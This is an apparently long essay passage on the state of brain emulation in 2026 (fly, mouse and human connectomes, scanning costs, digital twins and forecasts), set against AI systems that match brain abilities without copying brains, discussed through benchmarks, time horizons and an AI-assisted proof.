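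In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a brain model of this kind to a simulated body in a physics program. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said that the model was a complete emulation of the fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, and that the virtual fly produced several behaviours. The Human Progress article attributes these behaviours to the emulated brain's own circuits. Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest, calling the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and a first step.

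The walking calls for particular caution because FlyWire's map stops at the neck, leaving out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which contains much of the circuitry that coordinates the legs. Something other than mapped neurons therefore has to turn the brain's output into steps, and NeuroMechFly, the body software that Eon built on, can already produce a realistic walk with a simple controller. A video can't show how much of the walk comes from the copied brain. One way to find out would be to shuffle the wiring and see whether the fly still walks.

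A newer map includes the missing nerve cord. Berg and colleagues published it in *Cell* in 2026, using the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly. According to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), the map has about 166,700 neurons. Roughly a fifth of them are in the nerve cord. The data are free to use, and by September people were posting videos of "fly brains" playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

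The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber version admitted that it had learned one track too closely, couldn't play others, and made little use of what the fly "saw". Mineault criticizes this wave of videos without naming Eon, but anyone judging Eon's fly also needs to ask whether its loop is complete.

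Even a map of the whole central nervous system leaves out the body. In June 2026 another team published a map in *Nature* that traces how the fly's nervous system connects to the rest of its body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map suggests that many local loops control behaviour together, which challenges the view that the brain directs everything. If so, anyone who copies only the brain will have to supply a fair amount of the fly's control system from somewhere else.

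How a nervous system learns is the hardest thing to infer from a map of it. Researchers have to kill the animal and slice its brain to map the synapses, so they see the synapses at only one moment and can't observe them changing. They have to work out the rules by which synapses strengthen and weaken from other experiments, usually on a few cells at a time.

### The mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly. The most complete data come from MICrONS, a consortium funded by the American government. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse over nearly 20 hours, then sliced up the same tissue and mapped it. The map covers a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. By January 2025 people had checked and corrected the axons of a little over 1,700 of the roughly 120,000 neurons in the map.

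When a wiring map and activity recordings come from the same mouse, researchers can test how well one predicts the other. They can't do this with data from two different mice, because experience wires each mouse differently.

Some of the most accurate models of the mouse brain don't use its wiring. Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated the visual cortex, rather than emulating it, by training an artificial network on recordings made while mice watched films. The network predicts how individual neurons will respond to new films, and its artificial neurons respond most strongly to the same angles and positions as the real ones.

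Other teams build models from simulated cells. The Allen Institute's 2020 model of a column of visual cortex has about 230,000 neurons, and Yazan Billeh and colleagues adjusted its connections until the firing rates matched recordings. In 2023 another group found that the model did not reproduce the measured flow of current between the layers of the cortex, which it had not been fitted to. To fix this, they had to change the connection weights and add feedback from other areas. In late 2025 a Japanese and American team ran a model of the entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. No synapse-level map of a whole mouse cortex exists, so they based the model's wiring on averages.

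### The Blue Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project, the best-known attempt to build a mammal's brain from averaged data, began in Lausanne in 2005. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said in Oxford in 2009 that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later backed the much larger Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to lead. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising that project's aims and management, and Markram lost his leading role soon afterwards. The Blue Brain Project closed at the end of 2024 without having built a model of a human brain, or a model of a whole mouse brain that worked like a real one.

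It did produce a very detailed simulation of a piece of rat cortex. The largest version covers 36 cubic millimetres and has 14.2 billion synapses and 4.2 million neurons, about one twenty-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. The team had no wiring map, so they placed cells of each type at the densities anatomists had measured, let software connect them wherever their branches came close, and removed connections until the totals looked right. The simulated tissue showed spontaneous activity like that of a living rat and reproduced the results of several laboratory experiments, including one in which researchers silenced selected neurons.

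The physiologist Yves Frégnac objected that such a model is only "realistically connected in the statistical sense". Two neurons that lie close together may connect for reasons that have nothing to do with distance, and the method would miss those reasons. Matching the rat's activity also doesn't show that the model works as the rat does, since very different settings can produce similar rhythms, as in the crab's stomach. Zanichelli and colleagues add that some of the tests used data from other parts of the brain. For example, one of the main tests was the model's response to simulated whisker movements, but the model represents a part of the cortex that doesn't process whisker signals.

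Markram's forecast was wrong, but it is less clear whether his failure counts against emulation in general. The project tested a shortcut. It tried to do without the wiring map that the fly modellers relied on, and it produced a model that nobody could fully check.

### The human brain

The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail came from a woman's temporal cortex. Surgeons removed it during an operation for epilepsy. Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the map in 2024. It covers about 1.05 cubic millimetres of tissue, with roughly 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses. People had fully checked only 104 of the cells in the first release.

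A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the sample is

1.05 ÷ 1,200,000 ≈ 0.0000009,

or 0.00009 per cent, slightly less than a millionth of the brain. Published summaries disagree about this figure. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.00007 per cent in one place, which is close enough, and 0.000001 per cent in another, which is nearly a hundred times too small. Somebody probably wrote the fraction and added a per cent sign.

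Some supercomputer models have about as many neurons as a human brain. Hiroshi Yamaura and colleagues simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time, so one second of activity took almost ten minutes. The team tested the model on a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene, and one important type of cell fired at rates within the range seen in animals.

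Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai went further and modelled the whole brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, depending on how fast the neurons fired. Schons reports that the longest run simulated about five minutes of brain activity, and that the chips spent much of the run waiting for messages from each other.

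The wiring of Lu's model came from brain scans. An MRI scanner divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, and a related scan estimated how likely each cube was to connect to each of the others. Each cube would hold nearly 2 million neurons on average. The scans can show that many fibres run from one cube to another, but not which neuron in the first connects to which in the second. The program picked those connections at random, within limits such as the share that stay local. Yamaura's team also assigned connections by probability, with nearby neurons more likely to connect.

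That is why these models don't emulate anybody's brain, even roughly. What a neuron does depends on which other neurons send it signals. A network wired at random has the wrong connections even if its averages are right, so it can't contain anybody's memories or skills. The models come close to matching the brain's number of parts, but Lu's model still falls short, because its 47.8 trillion synapses are less than a third of the estimate for the neocortex alone.

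Lu's team compared their model with a living person. Its activity correlated with the person's brain scans at 0.75 across the cortex, and at over 0.98 in the areas that received the input. They also trained it to predict how people would rate emotional pictures, and its predictions correlated with the real ratings at about 0.66. But they had adjusted the model to fit scans of this kind before the comparison. The scans also measure blood flow, which reflects the combined activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so many networks with different internal steps could produce the same scans.

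| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped, synapse by synapse | What the leading models reproduce | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Whole animal, several times | Crawling; zigzagging towards a chemical | Learning, neuropeptides, most behaviours |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain; brain and nerve cord | Circuits for feeding and grooming | Learning, resting activity, gap junctions |
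| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2 per cent | Responses of the visual cortex | A full wiring map; most of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0.00009 per cent | Averaged brain scans, one eye reflex | Anybody's actual wiring |

### What a human scan would take

Growth in computing power since 2008 has made brain models much easier to run. Collecting the data they need is now the larger problem.

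To follow the thinnest branches of a neuron, a microscope has to divide the tissue into cubes about 10 nanometres wide. A cubic millimetre contains 10<sup>15</sup> of them. At 2 bytes each, the images of a whole human brain would take up

1.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 2 = 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> bytes,

or 2.4 zettabytes. That is over two million times the size of the wiring list that somebody would eventually extract from them. Compression can shrink such images by as much as 128 times without spoiling the tracing, which would bring the total down to about 19 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte).

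Taking the pictures is slow. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning one human brain in ten years would need about 30,000 electron microscopes. Scaling up a separate estimate for the mouse gives a similar number. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that 20 microscopes could scan a mouse brain in five years. A human brain is about 2,700 times larger, so at the same rate it would take about 270,000 years of microscope time, or 27,000 microscopes running for a decade.

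After the scan, people have to correct the tracing software's mistakes. Experts spent over 3.5 hours on each human neuron they checked. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people. Google has released a tracing program called PATHFINDER that, according to Schons, reduces the human work about eightyfold, but nearly 2 million years of work would remain.

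| Map | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | $16,500 |
| Recent maps of small animals | About $100 |
| Mouse, for checking alone | About $1,000 |
| Target for a mouse map costing $1 billion | About $10 |
| Target for a human map costing $1 billion | About $0.01 |

At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The cost per neuron has fallen about 165-fold since 1986 and would have to fall another 10,000-fold to reach one cent. Larger brains also have larger neurons with more branches to trace, which is why the cost per neuron is higher for mice than for flies and fish.

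Two newer methods might lower the cost. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to as much as twenty times its width, so ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses. They can also stain particular proteins to identify each synapse's type, which electron microscopes mostly can't show. The non-profit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, like a barcode, so that software can match up broken pieces of the same cell. Schons thinks these methods and PATHFINDER have made a full mouse map feasible in about five years, for $100 million or a few times that. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that it would take up to 17 years and several billion dollars. By simple extrapolation, Schons estimates that a first human map would still cost about $100 billion, and nobody has tried expansion microscopy at anything like that scale.

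X-ray imaging is much faster. An Asian-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE can image a cubic millimetre a minute, and at that speed one machine could image a human brain in a little over two years. But the cubes that make up its images are 300 nanometres wide instead of 10, so they show where cells and long fibres are but not the synapses.

### Why nobody can record a living human brain cell by cell

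Even with a perfect map, researchers would need a way to work out what each neuron does. In small animals, they can record the neurons' activity and adjust the model to match. Recording with light works well in young zebrafish because they are transparent. One team recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish, then scanned the same brain, and hoped to finish its wiring map in 2026.

Microscopes can't pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep in a mouse's brain because the tissue scatters too much light. The most neurons they have recorded at once is about a million, all near the surface of the cortex. This method also depends on altering the animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, which researchers can't do to people simply to make a map. Electrodes work in humans, but each one damages some living tissue on its way in. The best probes have picked up around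 100 neurons at a time, fewer than one in 800 million, for 10 or 20 minutes during brain surgery. Brain scanners cover the whole brain but blur hundreds of thousands of cells together.

Zanichelli and colleagues think this trade-off between coverage and detail is fundamental, and that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. They propose instead to learn from flies and fish how a neuron's shape, connections and proteins determine its behaviour, and then to infer the behaviour of human neurons from a scan of a dead brain. This may well work, since many proteins do the same job in flies and people. But Schons calls the approach speculative, and if the inference went wrong in some part of the human brain, there would be no recording to show where.

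### Digital twins

Several groups now aim to build digital twins of brains, which are less than full copies. A digital twin is a model of one particular person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. In a 2026 review, described in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues argue that a twin is limited by how much of the living brain anyone can measure, how finely, and how often, so the number of neurons a computer can simulate is the wrong yardstick. For a human brain, they propose combining electron microscopy of small samples, statistics about cell types and circuits, and MRI scans of the whole brain.

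Of those three, usually only the MRI would come from the person being modelled. The twin would therefore be specific to that person down to the scale of millimetres, and would use averages for finer detail. That could be enough to help a surgeon choose where to operate or a doctor predict how a disease will progress, but the twin wouldn't contain the person's memories.

Stanford University announced a project of this kind in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or 140 hours each, and train an AI model on it. Meta and Neuralink have released or begun similar models of human or mouse brains this year. Neuroscientists disagree about what such models will teach them. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*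 (2026) reports an exchange between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton on whether a model that predicts brain activity also explains it, and whether an explanation must include the body.

### "When, not if"

In May 2026 the Allen Institute wrote that scientists now regard human brain emulation as "a matter of when, not if", though probably a few decades away. It expects full emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly within three to eight years. Schons projects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these projections optimistic and says the human emulation could easily come 20 to 50 years later. He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, built from many people's data and without any individual's memories.

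These forecasts aren't independent, because the Allen Institute's article is about the 2025 report, which the institute's Anton Arkhipov wrote with Schons, Shiu and two others. People who spend their careers on a problem tend to think it can be solved. They also know it best, and these researchers have been frank about what is missing.

The other reading is that each new map has revealed more that a map leaves out. The Spanish science agency SINC takes this view in *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable* ("The connectome advances, but the brain is still a system too vast to grasp"). The worm's wiring turned out to be insufficient without neuropeptides, and the fly's without a body, and nobody knows what else a mouse's will need.

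The doubters are right that the wiring isn't enough, and they have reason to distrust predicted dates, since Markram missed his. But the record so far doesn't justify doubting that a nervous system can ever be copied. Biologists can measure the missing ingredients found so far, at least in small animals. The fly model did well without most of them, so the claim that nobody can usefully model a nervous system from its parts already looks too strong.

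The forecast for small animals is the most useful one to check, because it can be tested first and Schons's estimates for mice and people depend on it. By about 2034, somebody should have a virtual fly that walks, courts and learns from experience using wiring copied from a real one. If nobody has one by then, despite complete maps and cheap computing, the most likely explanation will be that flies depend on details the modellers left out, and the dates for people will have to be much later.

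## Doing what brains do without copying them

While some researchers were trying to copy the brains of worms and flies, others built AI systems that write software and prove theorems without modelling any animal's brain. In 2021 Kokotajlo argued that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence about how hard its abilities are to engineer. This is a reply to anyone who thinks the brain is too complex to match and expects these AI systems to stall because human abilities depend on that complexity.

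### Why an intricate brain is weak evidence

Kokotajlo thinks the brain would look just as complicated even if a large, simple network could do everything a person does. He points out that a bigger brain is harder to feed and give birth to, and that learning time is scarce. An animal with a childhood ten times as long would have far more chances to be eaten before it bred, so evolution favors instincts instead. Evolution can also find clever mechanisms easily, because it tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway. And an animal with a blank but capable brain might not care about having children, so perhaps most of the brain's intricacy is there to give it the right goals and adds nothing to its abilities.

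Probability theory gives a way to state this precisely. Let "hard" mean that engineers can get the brain's abilities only by reproducing most of its intricacy, and "easy" mean that a large, simple design would do. After an observation,

new odds of "hard" = old odds × P(observation | hard) ÷ P(observation | easy).

P(observation | hard) is the probability of making the observation if "hard" is true. The likelihood ratio is one of the two probabilities divided by the other. If it is close to 1, the observation should barely change anyone's mind. The table starts from even odds and uses invented numbers.

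| Observation | Probability if "hard" | Probability if "easy" | Likelihood ratio | New chance of "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brain is intricate | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 51% |
| The same, if evolution often settles for simple designs | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 66% |
| A large, simple network fails at what brains do | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 75% |
| A large, simple network succeeds | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 12.5% |

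Kokotajlo's reasons all support putting the second number in the first row near 1. A critic has to argue that it is much lower, as in the second row. That looks difficult, because wings and eyes are intricate too, yet engineers found simpler ways to fly and record images. The ratios in the last two rows are well away from 1, so building networks and seeing what they can do is a much better test than studying how complicated the brain is.

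### How to repair the complexity argument

Kokotajlo objects to concluding that powerful AI is far away just because some feature of the brain matters to how brains work and nobody can reproduce it. He thinks an argument from such a feature can be good, but its proponent must also show that the ability in question requires the feature and that engineers won't find the feature soon after they have enough computing power.

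It is hard to show that an ability requires a particular brain structure. Surgeons can show that brains need the structure by seeing what patients lose when it is damaged, but this doesn't show that a machine would need it too. Birds can't fly without feathers, but aeroplanes can. The evidence has to cover every way of producing the ability, including ways that no animal uses.

For the second, the critic has to allow that engineers can search through many designs automatically, study the brain for ideas, and make the system bigger. Greater size makes it easier to find a design that works. An engine with a hundred times the power for its weight, for example, would have got much cruder aircraft than the Wrights' off the ground. Kokotajlo cautions, though, that making a bad design bigger won't make it work.

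### Learning from little data

His own example is data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. People are far more data-efficient than AI. By age 13, a child has heard at most about 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many as the child has heard. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the human advantage, since a child also sees and touches things and starts with a brain that evolution has prepared for learning, but few people think these differences explain the whole gap.

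Kokotajlo sketches a better argument than simply pointing at the gap in learning efficiency, which would be the bad kind. The argument is that an AI would need to learn efficiently to change the world, because it would have to do things like run companies, lead armies and design chips. There are few examples of these to learn from, and a slow learner would make many damaging mistakes or become competent only after the world had changed. The argument also holds that this efficiency is unlikely to be found soon, since researchers had already tried for decades to make machines learn as efficiently as people. Larger networks do learn more from each example, but it holds that on this trend they would still lag behind people when they were a few orders of magnitude bigger, and that searching for a better design the way evolution did would take too much computing.

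He calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it. He made up plausible claims for it without checking them, and some seemed false to him. He also suspects that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as persuasively that aeroplanes would need a bird's energy efficiency or sense of balance. Aeroplanes turned out not to need a bird's efficiency, and the Wrights solved the problem of balance.

Later events have weakened both halves. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, a program that learned 26 Atari video games from about two hours of play each and beat the usual human benchmark on average. A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a program into unfamiliar games with no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's announcement of its model GPT-6 Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9 per cent. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra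 Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model got that score with OpenAI's own harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 62.7 per cent with the neutral harness that the test's organisers use for every company. Both results are impressive, but the difference between them suggests that a good part of the ability came from software that people had built around the model.

AI systems have become good at programming and mathematics while still learning inefficiently, so efficient learning isn't necessary for those skills. They had enormous amounts of text to learn from, and a computer can check answers in those subjects, so a model can practise on millions of problems without a teacher. The argument that efficient learning is necessary holds up better for work where experience is scarce and nobody finds out for years whether a decision was right. Most models also stop changing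 their parameters when training ends, so anything they learn while working lasts only as long as their notes. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the same fault in an emulation whose synapses never changed. Of the brain's features, efficient learning still seems the best basis for a repaired complexity argument.

### Twenty watts

A brain runs on about 20 watts. A single H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, the same as 35 brains. If the data centre Colossus 2 got all its computing performance from H100s, the chips would draw about a gigawatt, the same as 50 million brains. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the chips' actual draw should be lower, though cooling adds to the total.

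The building also serves many people at once, so comparing single tasks is fairer. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If the request would have taken a person ten minutes, the machine used less energy than the person's brain would have. A model that reasons for hours compares much less favorably, and the 2025 figures for short requests are a poor basis for estimating how much energy it uses.

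Training is where the gap is largest. Meta reported that the biggest version of Llama 3.1 took about 30.8 million hours of work on H100s. At full power, that comes to

30.8 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 21.6 million kilowatt-hours.

A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years if it draws 20 watts throughout, so the training took about as much energy as 6,000 brains use while growing up. But a company can run any number of copies of a trained model, while every child has to learn from scratch.

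Energy efficiency fails the first part of Kokotajlo's test for almost any ability. A data centre connected to a power station can use far more energy than a brain can get from food. The exception is a machine that has to carry its own power. A robot with a 700-watt chip would need a large battery or frequent charging, and one that relies on a distant data centre would need a fast and dependable connection. Energy costs also affect how many machines people can afford to run, but they don't prevent anyone from building one that thinks as well as a person.

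### Long tasks and a famous proof

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests models on them. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best figure in March 2025 was about an hour. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and on METR's coding and optimisation tasks the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

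The trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a LessWrong user, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

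A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard for a worker. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam (2026), compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test, which is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as "three or four days of any job".

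On the day METR published its results, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis limits the error in a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below a given number. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

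*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several different checking programs had found all the steps valid. Alpöge directed much of the work. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) retells his account that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

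So the proof shows that a machine can supply an essential idea for a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years, though not that it can solve such a problem alone. Carlsmith's sample test of mathematical ability, a perfect score on new Putnam problems, now looks modest, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. But good mathematicians also make their proofs understandable to others, and nobody can read the Riemann proof. Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

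### Mugs, bookshelves and judgement

Four days after that announcement, a team at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test on which the same kinds of model make mistakes that most people wouldn't. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each group is based on a question that was simple to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

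The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, and given several tries they could solve every family. When they had to be right on repeated tries and all the variants, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Randomly scattered mistakes would produce part of that fall, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. People make mistakes too, and the benchmark consists of tasks that a majority of people can do, not tasks that everybody gets right every time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in the spring of 2026, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail at simple things in general.

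Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped far less there than with text and symbols. It seems that the models often misread the picture in the first place, so further reasoning about it doesn't help much.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples from another visual test, which this AI company made with Scale AI. In one, the model sees a photograph of a long shelf of law books and must say whether two more would fit. They would, in the existing gaps. In another, it sees horses pulling ploughs and must say whether the chains are bearing the load. They are, because they're taut. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 got both questions wrong on all three attempts. Leading models were therefore still failing in this way in October 2026, on questions that need no expertise. Elorian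 presumably chose these examples because the models failed them, so they don't show how common such failures are.

They also matter for physical skill. People judge whether things will fit, and whether something is under tension, whenever they load a dishwasher or climb a ladder. Proofs and programming tasks reach a machine through a screen, so success at them is no evidence that it could mend a boiler in a cramped cupboard or dress a toddler. A robot would have to perceive such situations reliably and control its hands. Machines also still fail at some on-screen tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, and takes around 40 minutes per task.

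Judgement is the other clear weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

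Whether a computer can check the answer roughly explains where machines succeed and fail in late 2026. But machines struggle with the question about coffee mugs, which a computer can easily mark, and Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

### What is left of Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion

Landgrebe and Smith concluded that artificial general intelligence is impossible, partly because they think emulating the brain is the only way to engineer it. Nothing in the 2026 record directly refutes that conclusion. They define general intelligence as coping with the human world about as well as people do, and a system that misjudges a bookshelf and can't meet an employer's standard doesn't cope that well.

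The record is much stronger evidence against their reasons. They hold that a machine learning program is reliable only if new cases resemble its training examples. Claude's training examples included no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. They could answer that Lean made the result reliable, since it rejects every faulty step, whatever its source. That is fair, but it means that a program that is unreliable by itself can become part of a reliable system, as people do when they check one another's proofs.

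The claim that emulation is the only route also looks weaker. Before 2020, many people would have said that proving important theorems and writing large programs required a human mind. Machines now do both without modeling the brain. Landgrebe and Smith could still argue that other abilities require emulation, and they may be right about some of them. But they would need to explain why those abilities require it when these two didn't, because their argument that the brain is a complex system was supposed to cover all of them.

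### Whether the machines borrow from brains

Another objection is that these systems aren't really an alternative to the brain, because they learned from books, proofs and programs that human brains produced. The Wrights didn't build their aeroplane from pieces of birds, so perhaps an AI trained on human writing is a worse parallel to it than it seems.

The objection does weaken one use of the evidence. Kokotajlo thinks the largest uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive is how much "special sauce" it needs, meaning the useful structure that evolution put into brains and that engineers would have to supply. Language models start with random connection strengths in a regular pattern, which suggests that they need very little. But some of that structure could be coming from the text they are trained on. Human writing records which questions people found worth asking and which ways of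 answering them worked. If much of the models' ability comes from this record, their success doesn't show that a simple network could have developed the same ability from raw experience.

One reply is that people borrow just as heavily. Alpöge learned mathematics from other people's books, and nobody thinks this makes his ability any less his own. If the goal is to match the brain's ability, any means is allowed, including learning from a library. This reply seems right about individuals but works less well for humanity as a whole, because at some point people developed language and mathematics without anyone to learn from, and no group of machines has done anything comparable.

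Programs don't always need human examples to reach a high level of skill. In 2017 DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and let it play against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, which had learned from human games. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. A machine can't practice raising a child or running a hospital this way, so it may depend on human examples in areas like these for a long time.

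Language models learn from text, which is an output of the brain. A library, like the diary in Zanichelli and colleagues' example, doesn't hold enough information to determine the state of its writers' brains. A model that learns to produce similar text can use quite different internal steps.

### Why emulation remains open

For the same reason, the achievements of 2026 support the claim that circuits can match the brain in ability, one ability at a time, but have almost no bearing on whether anybody can emulate it. Nobody used an emulation to produce the Riemann proof, so Claude's part in it was about as probable if brains can be emulated as if they can't. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, as it was for the intricacy of the brain. The failures with mugs and bookshelves don't count against emulation either. A faithful copy of a human brain would presumably see the gaps on the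 shelf, because the person it came from does.

Better AI could indirectly affect when or whether somebody emulates a brain, by speeding up the tracing of neurons or by leaving people with less reason to pay for an emulation. But whether emulation is possible depends on how much biological detail a brain needs in order to work, and the theorems language models prove don't help answer that question.
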